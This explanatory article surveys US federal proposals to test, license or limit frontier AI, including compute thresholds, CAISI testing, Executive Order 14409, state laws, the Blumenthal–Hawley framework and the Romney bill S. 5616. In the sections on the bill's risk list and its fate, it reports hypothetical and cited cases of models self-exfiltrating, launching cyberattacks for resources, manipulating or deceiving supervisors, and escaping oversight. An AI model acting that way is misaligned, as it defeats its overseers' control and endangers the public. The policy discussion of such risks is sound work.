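# US Federal Bills to Require Testing, Licensing or Limits on Advanced AI

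## What a federal AI bill can require, and what the law requires now

Since 2023, members of the US Congress have written bills aimed at the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The proposals range from making developers publish their safety plans to forbidding anyone to build certain systems, with government tests, outside audits, licences and pauses in between. None had become law by early December 2026, and a company in the United States can still train and release a frontier model without federal approval.

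### How a bill moves through Congress

Any senator or representative can introduce a bill without cosponsors or anyone's consent, so a bill's existence is weak evidence that Congress wants it. Some sponsors first publish a discussion draft, which is bill text released for comment before it is formally introduced. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, did this in June 2026 with the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as Mollenkamp reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

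After a bill is introduced, it goes to one or more committees, depending on its subject. In the House, AI bills mostly go to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, which handles business regulation, or the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees the government's standards laboratory. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation covers both areas. Bills that create crimes or rights to sue can go to the Judiciary Committee of either chamber. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing, where witnesses testify, and whether to hold a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills get neither a hearing nor a markup and go no further.

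A bill that gets through committee markup still needs a majority in both chambers, which must pass identical wording. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 members, so a contested bill rarely passes with one party's votes alone. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congressional leaders sometimes add the text of a stalled bill to a larger one that Congress feels obliged to pass, such as the annual defense bill, so a proposal can become law without a markup of its own.

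Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end expires. The sponsor may reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again from the first step. The 119th Congress opened on 3 January 2025 and closes on 3 January 2027, so the AI bills of 2025 and 2026 have about a month left to become law.

### The kinds of requirement

The AI bills use the same few legal tools, often several in one bill. The tools differ mainly in who has to act first and whether anyone can block a model from being used.

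| Requirement | What a developer has to do | What could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or file information, such as a safety plan or reports of accidents | Nothing; silence or false statements can bring a fine |
| Evaluation mandate | Submit the model to testing | Skipping the test; a bad result only if the law attaches a consequence to it |
| Audit | Let an outside body check the developer's safety practices | Nothing directly; the auditor reports its findings |
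| Licensing | Get government permission before a stated activity | Refusal or withdrawal of the licence |
| Emergency suspension | Withdraw or restrict a model on an official's order | The order, once the official finds the danger that the law describes |
| Moratorium | Halt an activity until a stated condition is met | The halt itself, for everyone it covers |
| Ban | Never carry out the activity | The prohibition itself |

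An evaluation mandate requires a developer to have its model tested, but the model doesn't have to pass. If the law requires nothing more, the developer may release a model the day after it does very badly on the test. Licensing makes the activity unlawful until an official approves it, which puts the burden on the developer to show that the model is safe enough. The two are easily confused because under both, the government may examine a model before the public sees it. Emergency suspension puts the burden on the government, because the model is lawful until an official can point to a danger.

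Much of the disagreement is over that choice of burden. Supporters of licensing argue that some harms cannot be undone, so acting afterwards would be too late. Opponents answer that nobody yet knows how to certify a frontier model as safe, that a licensing office would be slow, and that the largest companies would handle the paperwork far more easily than their smaller rivals. Audits are partly an attempt to get expert scrutiny without requiring official approval. The Obernolte–Trahan draft takes this approach. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that it would rely on private-sector audits after training and give no federal agency a veto over release. A familiar weakness of audits is that the company being audited often pays the auditor.

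A law can also specify whether a duty begins at training, at internal use (when the developer's own staff run the model), or at deployment (when the developer makes the model available to people outside the company). A rule that begins at deployment does not cover a model that a developer keeps for itself, however powerful it is.

### Training compute as a trigger

Every bill also needs a rule for deciding which models or companies it covers. Several use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The best-known compute threshold, the level above which a rule applies, is 10^26 operations, or a one followed by 26 zeros.

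For an ordinary language model the number is simple to estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training data. The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 30,000 chips would need a little over three months, and renting them at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million.

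Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers partly because training above a high threshold is expensive, which spares universities and small firms without a list of exemptions. A developer can also calculate training compute before training starts, whereas it can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 operations as a trigger for reports to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the number is still used, for instance in California's law. People disagree about how well compute predicts what a model can do.

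A bill can also use company size as the trigger, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft does. Mollenkamp reports that its main duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Another possible trigger is what the model can do, which is closer to the actual worry but requires someone to design and run a test.

### Federal testing by agreement

Ordinary laws, including those on fraud, computer crime and defective products, apply to AI companies as they do to other companies. No federal statute requires a developer to submit a frontier model for testing or wait for approval, but the government does test models with the developers' consent.

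The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of this. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026.

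These agreements let the government evaluate a model before and after its public release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none. These versions show testers more of what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards, because a released model normally refuses requests such as help with a chemical weapon. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the focus as national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

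No statute establishes CAISI. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would do so, and would authorize $100 million a year for three years. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, as TechNews reported in *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

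In September, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI was therefore renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new abbreviation appears in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments on draft testing guidance. The official phrase covers AI in general, whereas some bills use "artificial superintelligence" for systems that match or exceed human ability across most or many tasks.

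### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump created a separate voluntary channel on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that the country could lose its technological edge under a similar policy (PBS, 2026). An executive order instructs federal agencies. It cannot impose new duties on private companies without statutory authority, and a later president can revoke it.

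Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests and a voluntary framework for developers. The tests measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides whether a model qualifies. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is over the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", the organizations that receive it early, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The government and the developer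 choose these partners together.

So the 30 days run before the early release to partners, although summaries of the order often say they run before the public launch. The order sets no penalty for a developer that doesn't take part and gives the government no power to hold back a model if test results raise alarm. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The tests cover only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI. The order doesn't mention CAISI and gives NIST's director only a consulting role, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought that reviews under the order might build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

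Outsiders will find it hard to judge how the framework operates. The White House announced on 3 August that it was final but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy is defensible, because a public list of hacking tests would help anyone who wanted to train a model for them. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers as independent assessors and publishing the criteria for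 trusted partners.

In September 2026 the White House also got Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to sign a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. The commitment set no deadlines at first, but at a meeting on 3 December the signatories (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI) agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that they promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and would aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline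 for finishing their work. A company would not break any law by missing these deadlines.

### Three state laws

The binding rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employee whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

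California and New York require disclosure, and Illinois also requires an audit. None of the three requires developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model. Zweifel-Keegan puts the state caps on liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million, which is modest for companies of this size. Even so, these laws are a large part of why Congress is under pressure to act, because many in the industry would prefer a single federal rule that overrides, or preempts, them.

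## The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework of 2023

None of those three states adopted licensing, but it had supporters from both parties in the Senate in 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Hawley circulated a five-point outline in June, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). The two senators announced a joint framework on 8 September, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, as Inside Privacy reported. The framework was an outline of roughly 500 words with no bill number, and no committee could vote on it.

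### What the senators proposed

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, has the full text under the title *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The first part would create an independent oversight body. Companies would have to register with it if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, they would have to register information about their models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants and would track technical progress and the economic effects of AI, including on jobs. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to stop the industry from gaining undue influence over them. The senators, both former state attorneys general, wanted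 Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too.

The other four parts cover much more than frontier models. The oversight body and injured people could sue AI companies for violating privacy or civil rights or causing other harms. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, does not apply to AI. It would also prohibit some harms that had already appeared, such as sexually explicit deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference. The senators also wanted export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that grossly violate human rights.

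The transparency part would require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the model. People would have a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system, providers would have to watermark deepfakes, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents. The consumer part would give people notice when a company uses AI to make decisions about them, a right to human review, and control over how AI systems use their personal data. It also calls for "strict limits" on generative AI involving children but does not specify them.

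### What the framework left open

The framework describes the licence in five sentences, which omit most of what a company would need to know. GPT-4 was one of the most capable models available in September 2023, but the senators gave no threshold of computing power, cost or ability that a developer could use to judge whether its own model was "sophisticated".

At a hearing on 12 September, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether the rules should cover the most powerful models of the moment or every model above a fixed level (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2025). Smith called this one of the critical questions but did not settle it. A fixed threshold at GPT-4's level would by now cover many models, including some that anyone can download, while one that rose with the most powerful models would exempt a dangerous model from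 licensing as soon as others surpassed it.

Ossoff then asked, "Who is the licensed entity?" Smith answered that the licence should mostly be for deployment, and compared it to the certification that Boeing needs before an airline can fly a new aircraft. Under that approach, the government would approve each model. The framework reads more like a licence for the company, because it makes approval conditional on the company maintaining certain programs, so one approval might cover a series of models.

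The senators also set no criteria for granting a licence. The text does not settle whether the oversight body could refuse a company that had all four programs in place but whose model did alarmingly badly in its own pre-deployment testing. It also includes no deadline for a decision, route of appeal or penalty, and does not mention withdrawing a licence. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, observed that appropriate licensing would first require definitions of its key elements. Smith thought the gaps were deliberate and reasonable at that stage. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was more pessimistic and told the hearing that Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill.

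### What the companies asked for in 2023, and in 2025

The best-known call for licensing came four months before the framework, from OpenAI, which would have needed a licence under it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a U.S. Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities". He proposed an agency that could also "take that license away", Cheddar reported. At the same hearing, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, disagreed and urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the technology itself.

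Nine days later Microsoft called for a new agency and for licences covering highly capable models and the data centers that train and run them, according to Fortune (2023). In September it endorsed the senators' framework. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) argued that the risks were too important and too poorly understood for self-regulation alone. He suggested that licensed developers might have to notify the government before large training runs, assess models for dangerous capabilities, and keep monitoring them after release. At the hearing he called licensing "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios and compared it to a driving licence, because a developer would have to meet the licensing requirements before making a model available.

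By May 2025, Altman and Smith were both warning against such an approval requirement. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, asked them what would happen if the United States copied Europe with a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Smith agreed, saying that pre-approval requirements, including those of states, "would really slow innovation". Fortune (2025) described Altman's testimony as "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier.

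Cruz's question was a leading one, and neither man rejected regulation altogether. Altman told another senator that self-regulation was not enough, but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. But official approval before release was the core of Smith's 2023 recommendations, and Altman's recommendations that year can plausibly be read as calling for it too.

### The case for asking permission first

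A licensing office can refuse permission before anyone gets hurt, whereas no court can undo a pandemic or retrieve a file that thousands of people have copied. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the September hearing that the parameters of even very large models would fit on a large USB drive. Licensing also gives the developer, which knows its model best, more reason to look for danger, because it must produce evidence to get approval. Without that requirement, bad test results would bring it only delay and embarrassment.

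Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, made a similar case to the Senate. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed scheme of approval regulation, quotes him as wanting "certain guarantees of security" before deployment. The usual precedents for such approval are aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that building a reactor and operating it require separate permissions.

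AI developers could likewise need separate licences to develop and deploy a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes that deployment licences are closer to the practice in other industries, but come too late if someone steals or leaks the model first. It suggests that a development licence could be a useful complement, with conditions such as security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. But officials would have to decide on that licence before anyone knew what the model could do, so they could judge only the company's precautions.

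These precedents also show that regulators can approve unsafe products. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Licensing gives regulators a chance to stop a dangerous product, but its usefulness depends on whether examiners can recognize the danger.

### Would it entrench the largest firms?

Delay, like paperwork, would hurt small applicants more than large ones, since waiting does more harm to a company with one product than to a company with fifty. Smith conceded the risk at the hearing, saying that a licence should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could manage it. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), which opposes licensing, cites a similar complaint that the European Union's AI Act significantly raises the barrier to market entry.

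Supporters can reply that a high compute threshold would spare small developers the paperwork, but it would also miss the kind of model that Smith himself described. He imagined an academic who builds a cheap model that does only four things well, one of which is helping someone create a new virus. A threshold low enough to catch that model would burden many harmless projects.

Microsoft could profit from its own proposal, which would require developers of highly capable models to run them in licensed data centers. It is one of the few companies that rent out such data centers on a large scale. Secure data centers are a sensible goal, but Microsoft's interest is a reason for Congress to write the license conditions itself rather than leave them to the likely license holders. The reversal of 2025 counts against the simplest suspicion, that the companies wanted licensing only to keep rivals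 out, although by then a new administration opposed to regulation had also made the request less useful to them.

### Open-weight models

Licensing would especially burden developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Withdrawing a licence would not remove copies already downloaded, and the developer cannot monitor how people use them. A cautious official would therefore demand much stronger evidence than for a model that stays on the company's own servers, and might refuse every powerful open release. Researchers and small companies that build on such models would then lose access to them too.

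Smith acknowledged that the effect on open-source models needed more thought. At the hearing, he said Microsoft was building safeguards into its data centers so open models could run there without causing harm. These safeguards apply only to people who choose to use those data centers. Ossoff raised the case of someone who loads a small model onto an offline device, and no witness had a way to police that.

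Advocates of licensing would say that irreversible releases most need a check beforehand. The logic is sound, but the benefit depends on which models are available elsewhere. Dally warned that developers who could not create models in the United States would create them in other countries. Denying a license to an American model could gain valuable time if that model would be the first with some dangerous ability. If an equally capable foreign model is already free to download, denial protects nobody and American developers lose their users.

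### The missing safety test

The hardest objection to answer is that there is no agreed safety test, and Microsoft's own testimony supports it. Smith wrote that the outer limits of these models' abilities "can only be determined in practice", for instance through controlled releases to users. If so, an examination before release cannot establish those limits.

One reply is to license in stages, as drug regulators do. At the May 2023 hearing, Gary Marcus, a New York University professor emeritus and critic of the AI industry, proposed something similar, in which independent scientists would evaluate a model before its wide release, much as in a clinical trial. Staging would limit the damage from a mistake. But the evidence would go out of date faster than evidence from a drug trial, because a drug's chemistry stays the same while users keep finding new ways to prompt a model and connect it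 to other software.

The other reply is to judge the company's procedures, as Blumenthal and Hawley did with their four programs. An official can check today whether a company has an incident-reporting system. But at the September hearing, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called audits, assessments and certifications necessary "half measures" that companies tend to turn into box-checking. He wanted outright prohibitions on some practices, such as emotion recognition. Congress would thus have to choose between a licence that requires proof of safety, which perhaps no developer can supply, and one that requires good procedures, which a company with a dangerous model may well have. A procedural licence is workable now, but it would justify much less confidence than an aircraft certificate.

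IBM's alternative is to regulate uses of AI, which avoids the problem because regulators would judge whether AI is safe for a specific job, such as screening loan applicants. This works well where the user is a bank or hospital that a regulator can find and punish. It does little to stop a criminal from using a general-purpose model to plan an attack, which is what most worries supporters of licensing.

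Opponents could also challenge licensing in court. American law disfavors rules that require people to get official permission before they speak, and some lawyers regard a chatbot's output as speech. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* considers licensing potentially worse than a ban on specific outputs, because the standard for approval before release is even more rigid. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that even if the First Amendment protects language models, an approval process can include enough procedural safeguards to survive a challenge. The framework has no such safeguards, so a bill would have had to add them.

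### What became of the framework

Several of the framework's narrower ideas also appeared in separate bills, some of which predated it. In June 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a roll-call vote that December, and Cruz objected. At the September hearing, Kennedy described a bill he had written with Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, to make owners of AI systems tell consumers when content is AI-generated and who owns the system. On the day of that hearing, Hawley joined Senators Amy Klobuchar, Chris Coons and Susan Collins in introducing a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. None of the three bills became law in that Congress.

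Congress did enact a prohibition on explicit deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, a bill by Cruz and Klobuchar that President Trump signed in May 2025, punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them. It places no duty on the developer of the model.

Blumenthal did not get the licensing bill he had hoped for by the end of 2023. In September 2025, he and Hawley introduced a bill on advanced AI, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, based on a mandatory federal testing program instead of a licensing body.

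## The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024

A different group of senators wrote a full bill. In April 2024 Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, published an outline with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined them for the bill, S. 5616, which Romney introduced on 19 December 2024. It included much of what the Blumenthal–Hawley framework lacked, such as a compute threshold, deadlines, an appeals process and prison terms. The bill expired fifteen days after its introduction, when the 118th Congress ended.

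### The April framework

The Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024) published a letter to the Senate's working group on AI with the outline attached. The outline proposed licensing future models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A developer would have to notify an overseer before starting a training run, build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons, and protect the model from theft. The model would then need to pass an evaluation and receive a licence before release. Licences would come in tiers, so a low-risk model might qualify for open release and a riskier one only for release to vetted customers or limited public use.

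The senators had not decided whether an interagency committee, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency should run the oversight, and asked for comments by 17 May, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Nicholas Reese, a professor at New York University, objected in PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say* that Commerce and NIST were not oversight agencies and would need new powers from Congress. He thought creating a new agency would be extreme, and preferred the Department of Homeland Security's existing office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The senators chose Commerce and wrote the powers it lacked into the bill.

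### The review office and its models

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within 180 days of enactment. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would have run it. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules on appointment and pay, which would have helped it compete with AI companies for engineers. Eight named agencies, including the NSA and the Energy Department, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more. The bill authorized $50 million. The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, could have supplied best practices and technical help.

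The bill kept the framework's threshold of 10^26 operations and its two kinds of model, and added a condition that the model be "accessible to users in the United States". This covers foreign models that Americans can use, although American fines and prison sentences may not deter a developer abroad. The condition is hard to reconcile with a review before release, when a model may have no users outside the company.

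Only Congress could change the threshold, but the Secretary of Commerce would send it recommendations at least every two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had warned in its comments on the framework that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in December 2024 by using about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the threshold. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to update the threshold itself.

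### From training to release

A developer's duties would start during development. Within a year of enactment, the office would issue binding standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The federal cybersecurity agency would set standards for protecting the model's parameters from theft. The developer would have to follow both sets of standards and report on its compliance at intervals set by later regulations. The bill dropped the framework's requirement for notice before each training run.

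Before deploying a model, the developer would run a test designed by the office, then submit the results with written notice that it intended to deploy. The sponsors called this a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan). The test would compare the danger from the model with a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a covered frontier model. For example, if 2 in 100 untrained volunteers could use a search engine to plan a step in making a pathogen, and 20 in 100 could do so with the model, the model's contribution would be 18 in 100. Because the baseline excludes every covered model, a developer could not improve its score by pointing out that a rival's released model was just as dangerous.

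The under secretary "may" open a review after receiving the notice, but would not have to. Once opened, a review would have to be finished within 90 days. Reviewers would grade the results against a standard rubric, decide whether the developer had done enough to reduce the listed risks, and check that it had obeyed the other rules. They could ask for more material, but the bill gave them no express power to test the model themselves. MIRI had objected to this kind of arrangement in May, writing that AI labs should not be "grading their own homework", and had asked for mandatory outside audits.

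The under secretary could prohibit deployment after finding that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks of the listed kinds to national security. The under secretary would have to notify the developer within five days of the end of the review and explain the decision. The developer could then request a second review, also limited to 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to decide. A company that failed both reviews and then appealed could wait about nine months for a final decision. The bill did not mention appeals to a court, though a company could probably sue under general administrative law.

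This is weaker than the framework's licence, because a model would be lawful until the office prohibited it. The sponsors advertised a "presumption of approval". The bill does not use that phrase, but it does put the burden of proof on the government. The sponsors compared the process to CFIUS, the interagency committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.

The bill made it unlawful to deploy a prohibited model, but did not expressly require a developer to wait while a review was under way. The Secretary could have fixed this with regulations on timing, and presumably would have, since a 90-day review makes little sense otherwise. Without such regulations, a company could publish an open-weight model the day after sending its notice, and a prohibition three months later would come too late to stop the release.

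Open-weight models would have been difficult for the office in any case. As MIRI pointed out, anyone who has a model's parameters can quickly and cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so an examiner should treat an open model as if it had no such training. The framework's tiers would have let the overseer address this by licensing a model for vetted customers but refusing a licence for open release. The bill dropped the tiers and provided only for prohibiting the model's deployment.

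Under the bill, anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison. Failing to comply with any other provision, such as by skipping the test, would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. Four days of fines at the maximum rate would exceed the highest cap on fines in current state laws.

### Chips, cloud services and data centers

The bill would have required sellers of advanced chips and companies that rent out computing power to identify their foreign customers. It covered chips in certain categories of the government's export-control list. The under secretary's standards would have required at least the customer's name, internet address and ultimate owners, and where the customer would use the product. Sellers would have had to keep these records and report potential customers or transactions that could endanger national security. The bill set no minimum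 size for cloud companies, so small hosting firms would have had the same duty as Amazon.

The duty applied only to dealings with a "foreign person", and the bill counted any company organized under American law as a US person, so a foreign group could avoid the questions by setting up a subsidiary in Delaware. The framework would have gone further by requiring sellers to report all large purchases and rentals of hardware for AI development, with special care over foreign customers.

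The bill would require owners of the largest data centers to report only the site's location and the owner's name. They could keep building, which the data-center moratorium proposed in 2026 would not allow. The reporting threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. That is roughly 100,000 chips if each has a peak of 10^15 operations a second, similar to Nvidia's H100. The threshold looks too high for its purpose, because a site with 30,000 such chips could train a covered model in a few months without appearing on the office's list.

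### Why only weapons and cyberattacks

The bill added radiological dangers, such as dirty bombs, to the framework's list and barred the under secretary from requiring tests for anything else. The senators gave most of their reasoning in their April letter. Defense, intelligence and energy officials had already warned about these threats, and President Biden's 2023 executive order had concentrated on them. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory had told a Senate committee that a small group working in secret with powerful AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The senators conceded that a determined person could already find much of the necessary information online, but they worried about a single tool that would assemble it for people with no expertise.

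The letter describes the framework as "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on matters such as fraud, bias and privacy, and does not claim that other risks are minor. A short list of risks also has practical merits. The government employs people who understand pathogens and nuclear material, and an official who may reject a model only because of weapons or cyberattack risks cannot easily reject one for its politics.

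The list leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and people cannot reliably stop it. This omission was MIRI's main criticism of the framework. The misuse that the senators feared requires a malicious person, but a model might do serious harm even while working for someone careful and well-meaning. MIRI's examples were a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, copies its own parameters to another computer, or manipulates the people supervising it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already committed to testing for such behavior. MIRI asked for the tests to begin during training, because a model that misbehaves on its own can do so before anyone outside the company has access to it.

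The senators had seven months to act on this and did not. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, nevertheless presented the bill as a safeguard against the "misuse and misalignment" of frontier models. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the bill contains no test for it. The cyber part of the test would measure the hacking skills a model needs to break out of its developer's systems, and MIRI accepted that security against thieves would at first help against a model trying to copy itself. The office would also have had to study unforeseen risks and report to Congress every two years. But the under secretary would have had no ground for refusing a model that deceived its supervisors in every trial if it was no use to a bomb-maker or a hacker.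 The review also did not cover internal use.

The sponsors' best defense is that nobody in 2024 could measure the risk of losing control of AI well enough to base a prohibition on it. MIRI itself wrote that testing for autonomy is much harder than testing for misuse, and that researchers had no reliable way to bring out everything a model can do. That is a good reason to keep loss of control off the list of grounds for refusal, at least at first, but it doesn't justify forbidding the office to require the tests, because the office could have learned from the results.

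Later events have strengthened the objection. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders to require that models be examined before internal as well as external deployment. They cited recent incidents in which models had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes.

### Reception and fate

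Policy groups that wanted regulation were enthusiastic. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) said the bill would provide "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation" and praised its combination of a 90-day limit and heavy penalties. That assessment is generous about the cost, since 90 days is a long time between competing releases, and about the security, since the reviews are optional and there is no waiting period.

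Moran said the sponsors had revised their plan after feedback from across the tech industry, but the bill expired before companies had much reason to take public positions on it. IBM had restated its opposition to licensing in June. Its head of government affairs, Chris Padilla, said in Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) that the courts should instead hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause. He also argued that a large community of outside developers would spot dangers in an open model better than one company examining its own product. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a developer can't pay more in damages than it owns, and an engineered pandemic would cost far more than that.

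Romney told Roll Call in June that Congress was unlikely to pass his proposal that year "because we move as slow as molasses". The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, and FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), a bill tracker, lists no action after its introduction. The bill expired on 3 January 2025, the day Romney's term ended, as he had chosen not to run for re-election. With so little time left, introducing the bill mainly put a finished text on the public record. Romney called it "a starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming Trump administration, and the Center for AI Policy called it a blueprint for 2025.

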